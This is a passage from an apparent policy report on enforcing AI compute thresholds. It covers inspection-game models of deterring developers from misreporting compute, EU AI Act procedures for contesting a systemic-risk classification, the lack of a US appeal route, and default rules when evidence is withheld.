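Checks also influence what developers declare in the first place. In the basic inspection model, a developer that cares only about money will report honestly if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

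The maximum EU fine for most large companies is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. If misreporting would save a developer 0.5 per cent of turnover, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.5 ÷ 3, or one in six, for the fine to deter it. The billing check above catches 60 per cent of the false declarations it is used on, so the authority would have to check at least 28 per cent of declarations at random.

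That calculation assumes the maximum fine. If the developer expected a fine of 1 per cent, detection would have to be more likely than not, and at 0.5 per cent even certain detection would not make honesty more profitable. Losses beyond the fine reduce the chance of detection the authority needs, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes such a loss in its version of the condition. If departing customers cost the developer another 2 per cent of turnover on top of the maximum fine, it would break even at a one-in-ten chance of detection.

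In an example from the same work, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80 per cent of the faults in those. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 per cent in one audit and about 69 per cent over three annual audits. The three-audit figure assumes that the audits are independent, but an inspector who accepts a false log once may well accept it again.

*Data Governance* concludes that better detection and better targeting help more than extra auditors. In its formula, however, doubling the number of inspected controls has the same effect as doubling the detection rate, so the argument depends on automated checks being cheap to repeat. For compute thresholds, targeting would mean focusing on declarations just below the limit.

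### What inspection games add

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking the rules. The outcome depends heavily on whether the inspector commits to a plan. *Audit Games* (2013) models an auditor, such as a hospital checking who opens patient records, that commits to a strategy before the other side chooses its best response.

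The simple condition for honesty holds only if the other side can see that commitment. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that when inspections are hidden, people respond to the chance of detection they expect, which may be lower than the real one. If the AI Office would catch 20 per cent of false declarations but a developer believed it would catch 10 per cent, the developer would expect an average penalty of 0.3 per cent of turnover and might cheat for a gain of 0.5 per cent. The office could avoid this by publishing how many declarations it checks, without saying which.

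If the inspector doesn't commit to an inspection rate in advance, higher fines can reduce inspections without reducing cheating. Suppose an inspection costs the authority €1 million, always detects a false declaration, and is worth €20 million to the authority when it does. The authority breaks even on inspections when 5 per cent of declarations are false. If more were false, it would inspect every declaration, and if fewer were, it would inspect none. In equilibrium, therefore, 5 per cent of declarations are false, and the authority inspects just often enough to make developers indifferent between honesty and cheating. For a gain from cheating of 0.5 per cent and a fine of 3 per cent, that means inspecting one declaration in six. Doubling the fine halves the inspection rate to one in twelve, but 5 per cent of declarations are still false.

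Researchers call this the "paradox of penalties". According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), later work has disputed whether it holds when the game is repeated or has more players. An authority can also avoid it by committing to a fixed inspection rate, so the paradox is a better argument for protecting the inspection budget than for lowering fines.

Very large fines paired with rare checks would be cheaper still, but they would ruin the occasional developer that an authority wrongly accused. *Strategic Classification* shows that an inspector who bears none of that harm would keep raising penalties and cut inspections towards zero. The EU's 3 per cent ceiling on fines prevents this, but it makes more checks necessary.

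*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a model by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods. The other side can count the visits and cheat safely once the inspector has used them all. In that model, the inspector must be present during a violation to catch it. But training records can reveal a false figure long afterwards, and the Commission has five years to impose a fine, so developers have less to gain from waiting for the inspectors to leave.

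These models also assume things that are often untrue of frontier AI. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models unannounced audits of whether companies have removed data from their AI models. It assumes that the auditor already knows a key characteristic of the AI model, for example from an official register. A developer that falsifies its records or never registers would undermine that assumption. The audit models are also of little help with honest mistakes, since a developer that doesn't know its figure is wrong has no reason to correct it.

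### Contesting a classification in the EU

The AI Act puts the burden of proof on the provider once a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider may argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the provider fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that contests its model's classification has to cast manifest doubt on the presumption that the model matches the most advanced ones. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept safeguards as a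 reason to avoid classification, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

A provider that notifies before training has to make this case about a model that does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned model with existing ones. The word "exceptionally" may also be hard to apply, because the threshold is now well behind the frontier and many providers with models just above it could reasonably claim that their models are not among the most advanced.

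Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It must also give reasons for its final decision. The systemic-risk duties apply throughout, so a provider cannot delay them by submitting weak arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the original information was seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

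The presumption does not help the Commission prove the compute figure. If a provider declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission suspects the true figure is 2 × 10^25, the Commission needs evidence for the higher figure before the burden shifts. Article 52 does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

If the Commission designates a model that the provider should have notified it about, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, so the provider may already have breached them. If the Commission designates a model for its equivalent capabilities or impact, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider.

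If the Commission designates a model based on equivalent capabilities or impact, the provider can request reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could ask from 1 September. If the Commission upheld the designation on 1 December, the provider could ask again from 1 June 2028. As worded, this route is not open to a provider whose arguments against the compute presumption failed, or to one that the Commission designated for failing to notify.

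Providers submit notifications and reassessment requests through EU SEND, a secure platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes the platform as protecting the confidentiality and authenticity of these submissions.

Under its procedural rules, the European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file under confidentiality terms, but its own staff cannot. When the rules were in draft, the industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for stronger rights of defence.

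### The missing appeal in the United States

No published US procedure lets a developer contest the NSA's finding that its model is a covered frontier model. A developer may not learn which tests its model passed or how close the model came to the threshold, so the developer would struggle to show that the NSA had made a mistake.

Lawyers writing for WSGR Data Advisor expect the process to work as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking. The unpublished framework may still contain a way to object.

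Developers formally have less need of an appeal in the United States than in Europe, because the American label brings no binding duties. Even so, a covered model might attract pressure to delay its release, or export controls like those on Anthropic's models in June. A developer could challenge export controls separately, but that would not necessarily correct the NSA's finding.

An appeal would not have to expose the benchmark. A reviewer with a security clearance could check the transcript, the model version and the scoring, then tell the developer whether the finding stood. The reviewer would have to be independent of the NSA for the review to add much.

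### What a refusal of access shows

A developer's refusal to grant access is evidence that its model is above the threshold only if developers of such models are more likely to refuse than others. Suppose again that 10 per cent of models declared below the threshold are above it. If 40 per cent of the developers of those models would refuse access and only 10 per cent of the others would, a refusal raises the probability that a model is above the threshold from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. If both groups are equally likely to refuse, the probability stays at 10 per cent.

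Developers can have innocent reasons for refusing, such as protecting trade secrets or doubting the evaluator's security, so a refusal under a voluntary scheme is weak evidence. In the EU, an honest developer risks a large fine by refusing, so fewer should do it. If only 2 per cent of honest developers refused, the probability in the example would rise to 69 per cent. That is still too low to treat as proof, but the Commission can punish the refusal without deciding whether the developer was hiding anything.

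The authority should also offer a safer form of access before drawing conclusions from a refusal. A developer's reason for refusing to send its weights is believable if the developer lets inspectors test the model on its own premises, but not if it rejects every option.

### Default rules when evidence is missing

An authority needs a rule for what happens if the evidence never arrives. Without one, a developer may gain by stalling.

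| Default | Main advantage | Main danger | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as above the threshold | The developer has a reason to produce its records | Burdens an honest developer that cannot produce them | The developer holds the evidence and withholds it |
| Extend the review | Gives both sides time to settle a real doubt | Either side can use it to delay | A test failed for technical reasons or ran out of time |
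| Accept the declaration | Cheap and quick | Rewards a developer that hides evidence | Independent records support a figure well below the threshold |

Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU authority could classify models itself when it suspects that their providers have not complied. This comes close to treating missing evidence as a sign that the model is above the threshold. But Article 52 allows designation when the Commission becomes aware of a model "presenting systemic risks", which seems to require more than a provider's failure to answer. The Commission would have a stronger case if it combined that failure with other evidence, such as cloud bills or unusually strong test results.

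The American order creates no licensing power, so the government would probably end up accepting the developer's position. If a developer refuses access and the government uses no other power, the developer can release the model.

Extending the review exposes the public to risk if the developer is allowed to sell the model in the meantime. Otherwise, the developer bears the cost of waiting, even when the authority caused the delay. A fixed end date would limit both problems.

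For compute thresholds, the best default is probably to treat a model as above the threshold for a limited time when its developer withholds records it should have. The developer would have to evaluate and secure the model, but could end this treatment by producing the records. An authority should be more careful about blocking a release on the same basis, because a lost launch is much harder to reverse than an unnecessary evaluation. If the evidence is missing because the authority lacked staff or ran a faulty test, the developer should not be penalized. The authority could extend the review once and then accept the developer's declaration, while keeping the right to reopen the case if new evidence appeared.
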